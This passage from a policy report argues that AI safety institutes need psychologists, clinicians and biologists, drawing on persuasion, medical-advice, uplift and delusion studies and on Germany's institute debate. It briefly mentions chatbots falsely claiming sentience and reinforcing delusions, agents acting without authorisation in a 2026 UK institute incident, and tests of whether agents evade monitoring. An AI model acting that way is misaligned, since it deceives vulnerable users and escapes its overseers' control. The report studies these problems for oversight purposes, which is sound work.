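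Statistical skill can also reduce the number of participants a study needs. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for people's opinions before and after the conversation and adjusted for the first answer. When the outcome is a rating on a scale and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, this method needs 36 per cent as many participants as asking only afterwards.

Sample size may also explain why studies disagree. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues agreed about tailoring but found that conversation was considerably more persuasive than a static message, and noted that their study was larger. The studies also differed in country and kind of interaction, so size is only one possible reason.

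### How far apart the research communities are

An institute that wants both kinds of skill has to recruit from communities that may seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then mapped coauthorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

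In this co-authorship network, 83.1 per cent of the links joined two people from the same community. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were connected within five co-author links, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels had been distributed at random. The two communities are therefore separated, but only moderately by the second measure.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the safety and ethics communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Most of this concentration is therefore a general feature of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody. Many researchers also share at least some vocabulary, since 51 per cent of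 the authors in the network had used terms from both fields.

The labels are a bigger problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared the labels on 4,317 of the papers with its own classification, which matched 81 per cent of the ethics labels but only 27 per cent of the safety labels. It classed most of the other "safety" papers as general machine learning or as reliability, which includes work on robustness to errors. Part of the measured gap may therefore be between ethics researchers and machine-learning researchers in general.

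In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed what safety research covers. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. When they mapped the terms that appeared together in titles and abstracts, the largest cluster concerned people, health, society, trust and accountability.

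The review concludes that safety research is broader than its reputation suggests, and that presenting it as mainly about human extinction may put off people who could contribute. The review probably understates the amount of work on extreme risks, because much of that work appears in preprints and on online forums, and it left out most preprints and all forum discussion. An abstract can also mention society without a sociologist having worked on the paper.

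Neither study directly measured the distance between engineers and social scientists. Many ethics papers at computing conferences are by computer scientists, and a psychologist who publishes in psychology journals wouldn't appear in Roytburg and Miller's data, so the real distance could well be greater than their figures. An institute can't assume that its engineers already know a suitable psychologist or could tell a good one from a bad one.

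### Engineers who run or commission the studies

A sceptic could accept all this evidence and still see no need to employ social scientists. Engineers understand statistics, they can recruit a thousand participants in days through websites like Prolific, and the formula for sample size is simple. If a question is too difficult, the institute can pay a university to answer it.

This argument has some merit. Engineers do run good experiments with people, and software companies routinely test changes on users. The UK institute also commissions research. It helped fund an Oxford Internet Institute survey that asked a representative sample of 2,000 UK adults how they used language models and how far they trusted them. It also supported *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a study by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, of how chatbots respond when users raise extremist or conspiratorial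 ideas. The institute would gain little by employing its own specialist in every extremist movement.

The arithmetic is the easy part of such a study, however. Researchers also have to decide what the control group does, how to ask about loneliness without suggesting an answer, and whether a change of four points matters in people's lives. An engineer can learn to do this, as a psychologist can learn to program, but it takes years, and a badly worded question produces a number that looks as precise as one from a well-worded question.

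Commissioning suits surveys of the public and studies of models already on sale, but it works less well for an unreleased model, because the company may allow only a few weeks for testing and may not want outsiders to see the model. A university would need a contract, ethical approval and the company's permission before it could begin. Staff who already have access and an approved study design could start much sooner.

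Hackenburg and Kirk, who worked on the UK institute's best-known studies, each worked at both the institute and Oxford, so they knew the models, the survey methods and the academic literature. This arrangement fits neither of the sceptic's options. A smaller institute could start with one or two researchers in joint posts and pay others to collect the data, as long as the researchers join before the engineers decide what to measure.

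## What medical researchers contribute

Medical researchers do some of the same work as social scientists. A psychiatrist and a psychologist might design similar trials of a companion chatbot. But the psychiatrist would also recognise the early signs of psychosis, know whom to exclude, and expect an ethics committee to review the plan first.

An AI safety body could use medical researchers' knowledge of health risks, their methods, and their experience of regulating products that help some people and harm others. Different professions have these strengths. A virologist knows little about treating depression, and a surgeon may never have designed a trial.

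### Medical advice in the hands of the public

Bad medical advice can sound sensible. Most people would see nothing wrong with telling someone with a sudden, severe headache to lie down in a dark room, but a doctor knows that such a headache can mean bleeding around the brain. A body that tests medical advice needs doctors to write the questions and mark the answers.

A good answer may still not help the person who asked. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) compared language models working alone with members of the public using the same models.

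Three doctors wrote ten patient scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each patient might have. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers.

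Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so nearly half of its answers included one.

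The researchers also checked how often each model mentioned a relevant condition during its conversations with participants.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Right action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Some of what the models could have told people therefore never came up, often because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more later in only seven of those. Participants also failed to use about half of the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, a third of which were correct, and people chose among them only slightly better than chance. The models were also inconsistent. One participant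 with the sudden headache got the advice about the dark room, while another who described it in very similar words was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then asked whether automated tests would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20 per cent on the scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. An institute that relied on automated tests alone would have missed the main finding.

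The study is weaker evidence about the chatbots people use now, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 using models released that spring, which are now several generations old. They expected newer models to do better in exams but were unsure whether users would benefit. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine somebody else's symptoms, and a patient who was actually ill and frightened might try harder or think less clearly.

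### Microsoft's simulated consultations

In October 2026 Microsoft published much more encouraging results in *Science*, and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors. The system starts with very little information about the patient and has to ask for the rest. The panel decides what to ask or which test to order, then revises its diagnosis based on the result, as KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes.

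The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group of more ordinary cases from emergency departments. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of the difficult cases. Physicians found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. The physicians were generalists working alone, so the study did not compare the system with a hospital's team of specialists.

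Microsoft's researchers tested whether an AI system can diagnose a case when every sensible question gets a reliable answer. In the Oxford study, the information came from people who did not know which symptoms mattered, and the same people had to decide what to do. MAI-DxO may solve part of that problem, because it asks for missing information instead of waiting for the user to offer it. But real patients also forget things, misunderstand questions and ignore advice, and Microsoft's researchers did not test for this. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, a doctor who leads Microsoft AI's health work, in a similar criticism of exam-style tests.

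Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, came a little closer to clinical practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of patients already treated in the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). However, the model relied on what hospital staff had already chosen to ask and write down.

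Microsoft's next study should fill some of the gap. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the patients independently. Until then, the *Science* results are good evidence that AI can diagnose difficult cases, perhaps better than a generalist can. A minister who wants to know whether people should ask a chatbot before calling a doctor needs a trial like the one at Oxford, but with current models.

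### People in mental distress

Chatbots can also make a mental illness worse over several weeks without giving a single answer that an examiner would mark wrong. Suppose a man who has hardly slept for a week writes at four in the morning that he has found a way to end all wars, and the chatbot helps him draft letters to world leaders. Each letter may be polite and well written, but a psychiatrist would focus more on his lack of sleep.

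Such cases can involve many people even if they are a tiny share of conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused or worsened their distress, and for some the conversation may have been a useful first step towards getting help.

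Doctors have begun to search patient records for harm from chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and colleagues (2026) searched the files of nearly 54,000 patients of a Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have damaged their mental health, for instance by reinforcing delusions. The true number is probably higher, because staff had no particular reason to ask about chatbots or record the answer. It is also hard to tell from a patient's file whether the chatbot made the illness worse or the illness led the patient to use the chatbot more.

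In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages, and these messages were much more common in long conversations. A test that stops after three replies would probably miss the problem. The researchers selected people who reported harm, so the study can't show how common such harm is.

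Most of this needs clinical judgement as well as survey skills. A clinician can tell an unusual belief from a delusion and can arrange for somebody to be on call during a trial in case a participant becomes suicidal.

### Biological misuse and uplift studies

Governments worry that AI could help people without scientific training start an epidemic. Models now do well on written biology questions, but much laboratory work depends on practical skill. Virologists and infectious-disease specialists know which steps beginners usually fail, so they can help evaluators choose tasks that measure real ability.

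The most direct way to find out is an uplift study. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran one in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone, and gave them five laboratory tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

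The results for single tasks were a little more worrying. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including one basic task where its rate was 69 per cent, against 55 per cent for the group without AI. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

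The range is wide partly because so few people finished. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a study would need about 320 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. That is four times as many novices, and each would need weeks of laboratory space and supervision.

A cheaper test can give a different impression. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible, since a person can write a much better plan and still fail in the laboratory. Medical researchers are used to this problem, because a drug that works in a dish often fails in patients. Both trials used models from 2025, so institutes need to repeat them as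 models improve.

### Staged trials and ethics committees

Drug developers expose people to a new substance in stages. They usually begin with a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose, then give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. They compare it with existing treatment only after that, in a large trial, often with thousands of patients. If something goes wrong at an early stage, few people are at risk.

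An AI safety body could test a health chatbot in much the same way:

- It starts with automated questions and simulated patients, which put nobody at risk.
- Paid volunteers act out invented scenarios, as in the Oxford study.
- A few hundred people with real symptoms use the chatbot while a clinician reads the conversations and can step in.
- The company releases it gradually, and researchers compare early users with people who are still waiting.

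Bean and colleagues recommend a similar progression, with more realistic tests once models succeed in scenarios. Companies often release products gradually, but they don't necessarily measure the effects on users' health.

Medicine also has strict practices for running trials. Researchers publish their plan in advance, including the main outcome they will measure, so that they cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards. In large trials, an independent committee often sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early if one group is doing badly. The Oxford team registered its plan, and later had to replace 98 participants because the models those participants were using had failed to respond. The team also changed its rule for when to stop collecting data and said so in the paper, so readers can judge whether the change mattered.

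An ethics committee reviews the plan before a study starts. Its members, who normally include people from outside the research team's field, ask whether the risk is reasonable, whether participants understand it, whether they can leave the study, and who will help them if they are harmed. A committee at the Oxford Internet Institute approved the medical-advice study. The study used invented symptoms, so no participant relied on a chatbot during a real emergency.

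Such committees could review most human-participant studies of AI without much change. They have less experience protecting people outside a study. An AI agent can affect those people if it reaches the live internet, as agents did in the UK institute's tests in July 2026. An institute would have to add computer security experts to the committee and ask it to consider outsiders as well as volunteers.

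The rules also leave out much of what companies do. A university researcher needs approval to show 200 people a friendlier chatbot, but a company can usually make the same change for millions of customers as an ordinary product update. Facebook's experiment on about 689,000 users, published in 2014, caused an outcry because the company had altered the emotional content of their news feeds without asking them to consent to the experiment.

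Ethical review can take weeks or months, which is a problem if a company lends an institute a model for only three weeks. The institute could ask a committee to approve a standard study in advance, then repeat the study with each new model. It would need new approval only if a study added a new risk, for example by recruiting teenagers.

### Reports of harm after release

Trials miss rare harm because they include too few people. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would seriously harm 10,000 people out of 100 million users. But a study of 1,298 people would have only about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one such person. Researchers would need about 30,000 participants for a 95 per cent chance.

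Health authorities therefore keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Britain began its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, a drug many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors, patients and relatives can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it.

The total number of reports reveals little, because popular drugs attract more of them. Analysts often calculate a proportional reporting ratio, which compares how large a share of the reports concern one problem. Suppose 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all other chatbots:

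Ratio = (40 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4

Delusions are four times as prominent in the reports about the first chatbot. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot causes delusions. It may attract more people who are already ill, or a newspaper story may have encouraged its users to report them.

An AI version of the scheme would need a single public form for users, relatives and doctors, asking for the name of the model, the date and, if the user agrees, the conversation. AI companies could investigate reports better than drug companies in one respect, because they often keep the conversations and know which model version produced them. The EU's AI Act already requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but a company can only report harm that it finds out about and recognises as serious.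 A psychiatrist who sees three similar patients in a month might notice a pattern before the company does, but she would need somewhere to report it.

### The AI Airlock and products with uneven effects

Medical regulators have long dealt with products that help most users and injure a few. The average effect can hide those injuries. If a companion chatbot makes 90 people feel two points less lonely and ten people feel ten points lonelier, the group's average loneliness still falls by 0.8 points. A drug regulator would ask who the ten were and whether anybody could have identified them beforehand. It might approve the product with a warning, restrict it to certain patients or require a doctor to supervise its use.

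These decisions depend on the product's intended purpose, as stated by its maker. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In 2024 the agency began the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and regulators try out existing rules on new products under controlled conditions. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the four case studies in the first phase. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants.

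Several of the seven were hard to classify. TORTUS listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. If it also suggests a diagnostic code, it may influence the diagnosis. Numan, a weight-loss treatment company, brought an AI system that talks to customers and monitors them. The regulators had to ask when such a product becomes medical care rather than wellness support.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found that controlled tests did not adequately reproduce performance in real use, so makers should plan their monitoring before they release a product. Products built on language models could drift into functions outside their intended purpose if they lacked active safeguards. The agency also warned that human oversight may weaken over time. When a system is nearly always right, people tend to check it less carefully. This matters beyond medicine because many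 AI developers rely on a human reviewer as their main safeguard.

The Airlock also found that makers should not confuse a statistically detectable change with a clinically important one. With a million patients, a company could detect a difference in accuracy too small to affect anyone's treatment. A clinician has to say how large a change would matter before a statistician can work out how many patients to include.

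These findings are useful but come from a small programme. The companies volunteered, some products went through simulations only, and the conclusions rest partly on expert workshops. An independent evaluation found that participants were satisfied with the programme but wanted the agency to turn its lessons into clearer guidance.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Slow studies of chatbots go out of date quickly because a company can change one overnight, whereas a drug keeps the same composition after approval. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the results about 16 months later.

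Drug trials also test a substance for a particular condition, but a person might ask the same chatbot about homework, a tax form and chest pain, and nobody can run a trial for every use. An institute could still pick the few uses where mistakes do the most damage, such as deciding whether to call an ambulance, and test those each time a major model comes out.

The comparison with drug trials is weakest for deliberate misuse. A drug mainly affects the person who takes it, and researchers can follow that person in a trial. Somebody who uses a model to build a weapon harms people who have never used the model, so every participant in a trial could be satisfied and healthy while the danger went undetected. Antibiotics are a partial parallel because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, but no patient takes an antibiotic for that purpose.

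A medicine's use or composition can change after approval. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved for, and manufacturers regularly update flu vaccines to match the strains in circulation without repeating the full set of trials. Regulators accept these vaccine updates because the manufacturing method stays the same and they know in advance what kind of change to expect.

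The MHRA is considering similar arrangements for AI devices, called predetermined change control plans. The maker describes in advance which changes it may make and what tests the new version must pass. For example, a company that retrains a program for summarising hospital records might be allowed to release the new version only if it misses no more allergies than the old one on a fixed set of records. The MHRA acknowledges that its existing rules were largely written for static, predictable devices, and recommends clearer guidance on how much a plan may cover.

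Such a plan suits a product with a single use. It would work less well for a frontier model, because developers often discover its new abilities only after training and so can't list them in advance. An institute could instead agree with companies on which events require a new test, such as further training, access to new tools or a change to the instructions on how to respond to distressed users.

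A company can withdraw an AI model within minutes if the model runs on the company's own servers, while a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes. Open-weight models can't be withdrawn this way, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it.

Medicine's methods suit AI better than its approval system does. Randomised trials, ethical review and harm reporting work for a product that changes, as long as researchers record which version people used. But a single approval based on years of trials would often apply to a model that no longer exists.

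### Doctors on staff or help from health regulators

A government with a health regulator might conclude that its AI safety body can leave medicine alone. Britain's MHRA has legal powers, clinical staff and decades of experience with trials and side effects. Britain is also about to reform its rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) contains the advice of a commission that the agency set up in 2025. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the commission made 44 recommendations. The government set out its plans on 6 October in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

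The commission considered accountability, clinical practice and how health organisations manage AI, as well as devices, according to the official summary reproduced in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Its work should help hospitals decide who is responsible when a doctor follows a bad suggestion from an AI system.

Health regulation still has important gaps. The MHRA has no authority over products that don't count as medical devices, which may include a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. In 2024, about one in six American adults consulted chatbots for health information at least once a month. The Airlock team recommended that developers, health services and professional bodies find a common approach to such products.

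A health regulator usually examines a specific product, while an AI safety body may get access to the underlying model before release, when the company can still change it easily. Somebody at the safety body has to recognise a medical problem at that point, or at least know whom to ask. Biological misuse also falls largely outside the work of a medicines regulator, which assesses products intended as treatments.

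An institute could cover these gaps without hiring a doctor from every speciality. It could employ an epidemiologist or trial specialist to design studies, a psychiatrist for two or three days a week, and a biologist who understands laboratory work and security. It could pay hospital specialists by the day to answer questions on subjects such as insulin doses or eye disease. The permanent staff would mainly decide which questions to ask and whether the answers are good enough.

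The Airlock offers a model for cooperation. Its expert committee includes the National Health Service, the data protection regulator and the authority that oversees health research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the UK institute is part of, sits on the governance board, so the institute and the MHRA already have a connection. They could use it to agree who acts when the institute finds that a general chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The institute can't order the company to fix the chatbot, and the MHRA may lack the authority to.

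## The case for a narrow technical body and the cost of mixing disciplines

A government may agree that psychologists and doctors could do useful research on AI and still want its own AI safety body to stay small and technical. It can limit the body's mandate to a few risks, or it can limit the staff mostly to engineers. The case for limiting the mandate is much stronger, but people in the German debate have tended not to distinguish between these two limits.

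### Bitkom, Kira and the DFKI researchers

Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 companies, wants the German institute to concentrate on four threats from frontier models: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and mass manipulation. It does not want the institute to cover labour law, consumer protection, data protection or AI ethics. In a press statement the day after the government decided to create the institute, Bitkom (2026) said that others already dealt with these subjects competently.

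Some of Bitkom's members probably sell or use systems that a broader institute might examine, such as software that sorts job applications, so they have an interest in keeping its remit narrow. But Bitkom would also exclude subjects its members care about, such as AI competitiveness and the building of data centres. It wants other parts of government to handle these and to ask the institute for technical advice when they need it. Bitkom calls this "mission discipline" and expects it to help the institute resist political capture.

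The think tank Kira wants something similar. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) proposed at most three aims: spotting new trends in AI early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on AI-enabled threats to national security. They wrote that the institute should not study the social consequences of AI in general. KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, wants an even narrower institute. Its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), calls for one that would prepare Germany for cyberattacks that use AI. It also wants Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems for detecting and stopping attacks, and its members could presumably supply those systems.

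Wählisch reports that researchers at the computer-science institute DFKI want a much broader remit, covering ethics, privacy and human oversight of AI, as well as its use in workplaces, medicine, policing and public services. He writes that Bitkom has in mind a specialist laboratory, while the DFKI researchers want a public institution that examines how AI affects people across society.

DFKI's work helps explain why its researchers see ethics as part of safety. DFKI's *IASEAI2026 conference* describes GRACE, a design in which one part of an AI agent decides which actions are morally permitted and another chooses among them. A "moral instructor", usually a human, trains the first part through feedback. The example is an AI therapy assistant. An engineer can make such an assistant follow a rule about what to tell a suicidal patient, but someone with other expertise has to supply the rule.

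The two camps may be closer than their lists suggest. Kevin Baum, who worked on GRACE and on a concept for a German institute, told CERTAIN that the structure must be "a roof with interfaces" to AI companies, standards bodies, scientists and government agencies. Such an institute could cover many subjects and leave most of the research to others. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* quotes DFKI chief executive Antonio Krüger as wanting an institute that follows AI's development and risks and continuously advises the government, a role Bitkom could endorse.

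The government has not chosen between them. It started with cybersecurity and plans to add more subjects to the institute's work in a second phase. According to Pralle and colleagues, it also wants the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced AI and pass security findings on to business and civil society. It has not said what the limits of the wider mandate would be.

### The staff for four threats

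Bitkom's own mandate would need more than engineers. The table gives a judgement of what each of its four threats requires.

| Threat | What engineers can do alone | Whom else the institute would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Run a model against test networks | People who know how a hospital or bank would cope with an attack |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Put written questions to the model and score the answers against a key | Virologists and chemists, and people who can run uplift studies |
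| Loss of human control | Test whether an agent evades monitoring | Psychologists who study how attentively people supervise machines |
| Mass manipulation | Score the arguments a model writes | Survey researchers who can measure whether people change their minds |

Pralle and colleagues would add specialised models that can create comparable dangers, such as genome language models, which are trained on genetic sequences and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. An engineer could run such a model without knowing whether its output was dangerous.

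Supporters of a narrow German institute usually point to Britain as the model, but the British record only partly supports them. Fox and Leicht credited the UK institute's focus on national security for its early lead in some areas of technical research. Bitkom cites the institute's study in *Science* as proof of excellence, but that is presumably the study of political persuasion, which was a very large experiment in social science. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) found that most early institutes, particularly the British and American ones, wanted to contribute to AI safety from a technical and empirical perspective, mainly through their own experts. An empirical approach can include experiments on voters as well as hacking tests.

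### Experts, money and time

The best practical argument for a narrow mandate is that a new institute has few people. Adding the DFKI researchers' seven subjects to Bitkom's four threats would give it eleven subjects to cover. An institute with 250 staff, about the size of the British one, could assign roughly 60 people to each of the four threats, or 23 to each of the eleven subjects, counting managers and administrators. With 50 staff, it would have four or five for each of the eleven. Four people can read the research on AI in policing and write a sensible briefing, but they can't also build tests, run them on every major model and check the results.

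Each subject in a mandate gives someone grounds to complain that the institute is neglecting it. Although no director would divide the staff equally, one who answers every complaint with two new posts will soon have a thin team in every subject.

A broad remit also slows the institute down. If it studies medical chatbots, the health ministry will expect to comment on its reports, and if it studies hiring software, the labour ministry will too. Bitkom wants the institute to work like a high-performance start-up inside government, which would be hard with six ministries reading every draft. Such delays matter because a minister needs advice within days when a company releases a model that can break into banks' computer systems.

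These arguments are about the mandate. Hiring a psychologist doesn't involve another ministry or use up any of the country's few experts on frontier models. Her salary comes out of the same budget, but she will also need some of an engineer's time to set up the model for her experiment. A study of manipulation is worth the engineer's time, because the engineer couldn't do it alone.

### What AI companies will accept

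Companies decide whether to lend an institute an unreleased model, and Pralle and colleagues argue that an unclear mandate makes them less willing. A developer needs to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may later move towards regulation. Fox and Leicht also argue that an adviser can more easily build the trust needed for security work if it doesn't regulate as well.

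A narrow mandate might also make companies more willing to lend their models for testing. A company might gladly allow a test of whether its model can attack a power grid, because it probably wants to know about that danger. But it might find reasons to refuse a test of whether the model marks down job applicants with Turkish names, because a rejected applicant could use the findings as evidence in court.

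Much of this is about clarity, though. A government could let companies know what to expect by writing down a broad mandate, stating that the institute has no regulatory role, and letting it agree with each company which tests it will run on an unreleased model. Germany's present arrangement, in which a security institute will grow by an unspecified amount in a second phase, is probably less reassuring to companies than either a narrow mandate or a clear broad one.

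Companies have less reason to object to the testers' professions. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial on chatbot use and loneliness with nearly 1,000 people, so at least one leading developer considered such work worth doing.

### The quarrel over the word "safety"

In March 2024 the US government's AI advisory committee held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. Until a few years earlier, a small group of people worried about catastrophe had used the term mostly among themselves. By 2024 it also covered biased lending, deepfakes and the ethnic mix of people in AI-generated pictures. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) collects objections to this broader definition.

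Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, wanted one name for preventing that and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. He argued that the problems differ, so people should think about them separately. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, asked people simply to say which concern they meant. Others feared that work on biological weapons might lose Republican support if the public came to associate "safety" with the controversy over Google's Gemini, which had recently infuriated conservatives by drawing America's founding fathers as Black.

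Alondra Nelson, who had called for a sociotechnical approach the year before, disputed this history of the word "safety". She said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used it broadly, and that Britain's new institute had narrowed it. She added that there was some support in both parties for addressing the vice-president's examples of AI harm: damage to young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers.

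Albergotti himself thought no single agency could handle every effect of AI. He argued that if the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions, it would do all of it badly.

The comparison is a good argument for limiting the body's mandate, but a poor one for limiting its staff to technical specialists. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has its own office of occupational doctors and nurses, because an inspector who can measure the solvent in a paint shop's air may not recognise its effects on the painters. The 1970 law that created OSHA also created a separate research institute, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, whose staff have included epidemiologists and psychologists.

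Events in 2025 partly confirmed the political warning. Albergotti had described the US institute's mandate as running from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. After the change of government, only the security part clearly survived. The new administration evidently found security work easier to keep, but doing that work did not protect the centre's freedom to publish.

Bitkom's mandate includes mass manipulation, so it would not keep a German institute out of partisan disputes either. Any institute that studies political persuasion has to choose which issues to test and which claims to count as false, and some party may call the result censorship. An institute could avoid this only by dropping the subject, which few supporters of a security mandate would want.

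A narrow definition can also leave out dangers that aren't social. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment from an American advocacy group, described the new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new focus excluded bias and freedom of speech. The group was content to leave bias open to debate but worried about malfunctions. If an AI system running a power grid fails, people lose power even though nobody attacked it. The group compared the new focus to caring about who flies an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane works.

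The worry proved reasonable, since the agents in the UK institute's July 2026 incident acted without authorisation. The institute had kept studying such behaviour under its new name, so its work narrowed less than the announcement suggested. But a government drafting a new mandate would be wise to include accidents explicitly.

### Regulators for health, work and data

Bitkom can fairly ask what a new institute would add. Germany already has a medicines and medical devices agency, federal and state data protection authorities, and an anti-discrimination agency. Its works councils, which employees elect, have a legal say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Most police forces belong to the states, so a federal institute that studied policing would have to negotiate with up to 16 interior ministries.

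A narrow technical body could add to existing oversight by getting access to models before release. A data protection officer usually sees a product only after a company has started using it, and may have no staff who can test the underlying model. If a hundred employers buy hiring software built on the same model, each employer's works council could examine its own installation and miss a fault common to all of them.

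A narrow institute could tell the other authorities what it finds, but this would conflict with the argument about company trust. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might give its two host agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer. The same restriction would presumably apply to a labour or health authority. The institute might then discover before release that a model gives dangerous advice about insulin, but be unable to tell the medicines agency which model it was.

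General findings would still be useful. The institute could report that several current models rank CVs differently when only the name changes, and describe the test. Another authority could then repeat the test on products already on sale, which it can examine without anyone's permission. If a fault endangered life, the institute would need an exception, agreed with companies in advance. Wählisch asks which authority could require a company to correct a serious fault, and the German government has not yet said.

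An AI safety body is justified in leaving a subject to another regulator only if that regulator has powers over the product and can learn what the body's testers know. Data protection probably comes closest to meeting both conditions. Medical regulators may not have powers over general chatbots that give medical advice.

Even then, the institute would need staff who can recognise a problem outside its mandate, if only to pass it on.

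### Grants for mixed research

Sceptics can also argue that mixing disciplines costs more than it yields. Studies of university research support some of this.

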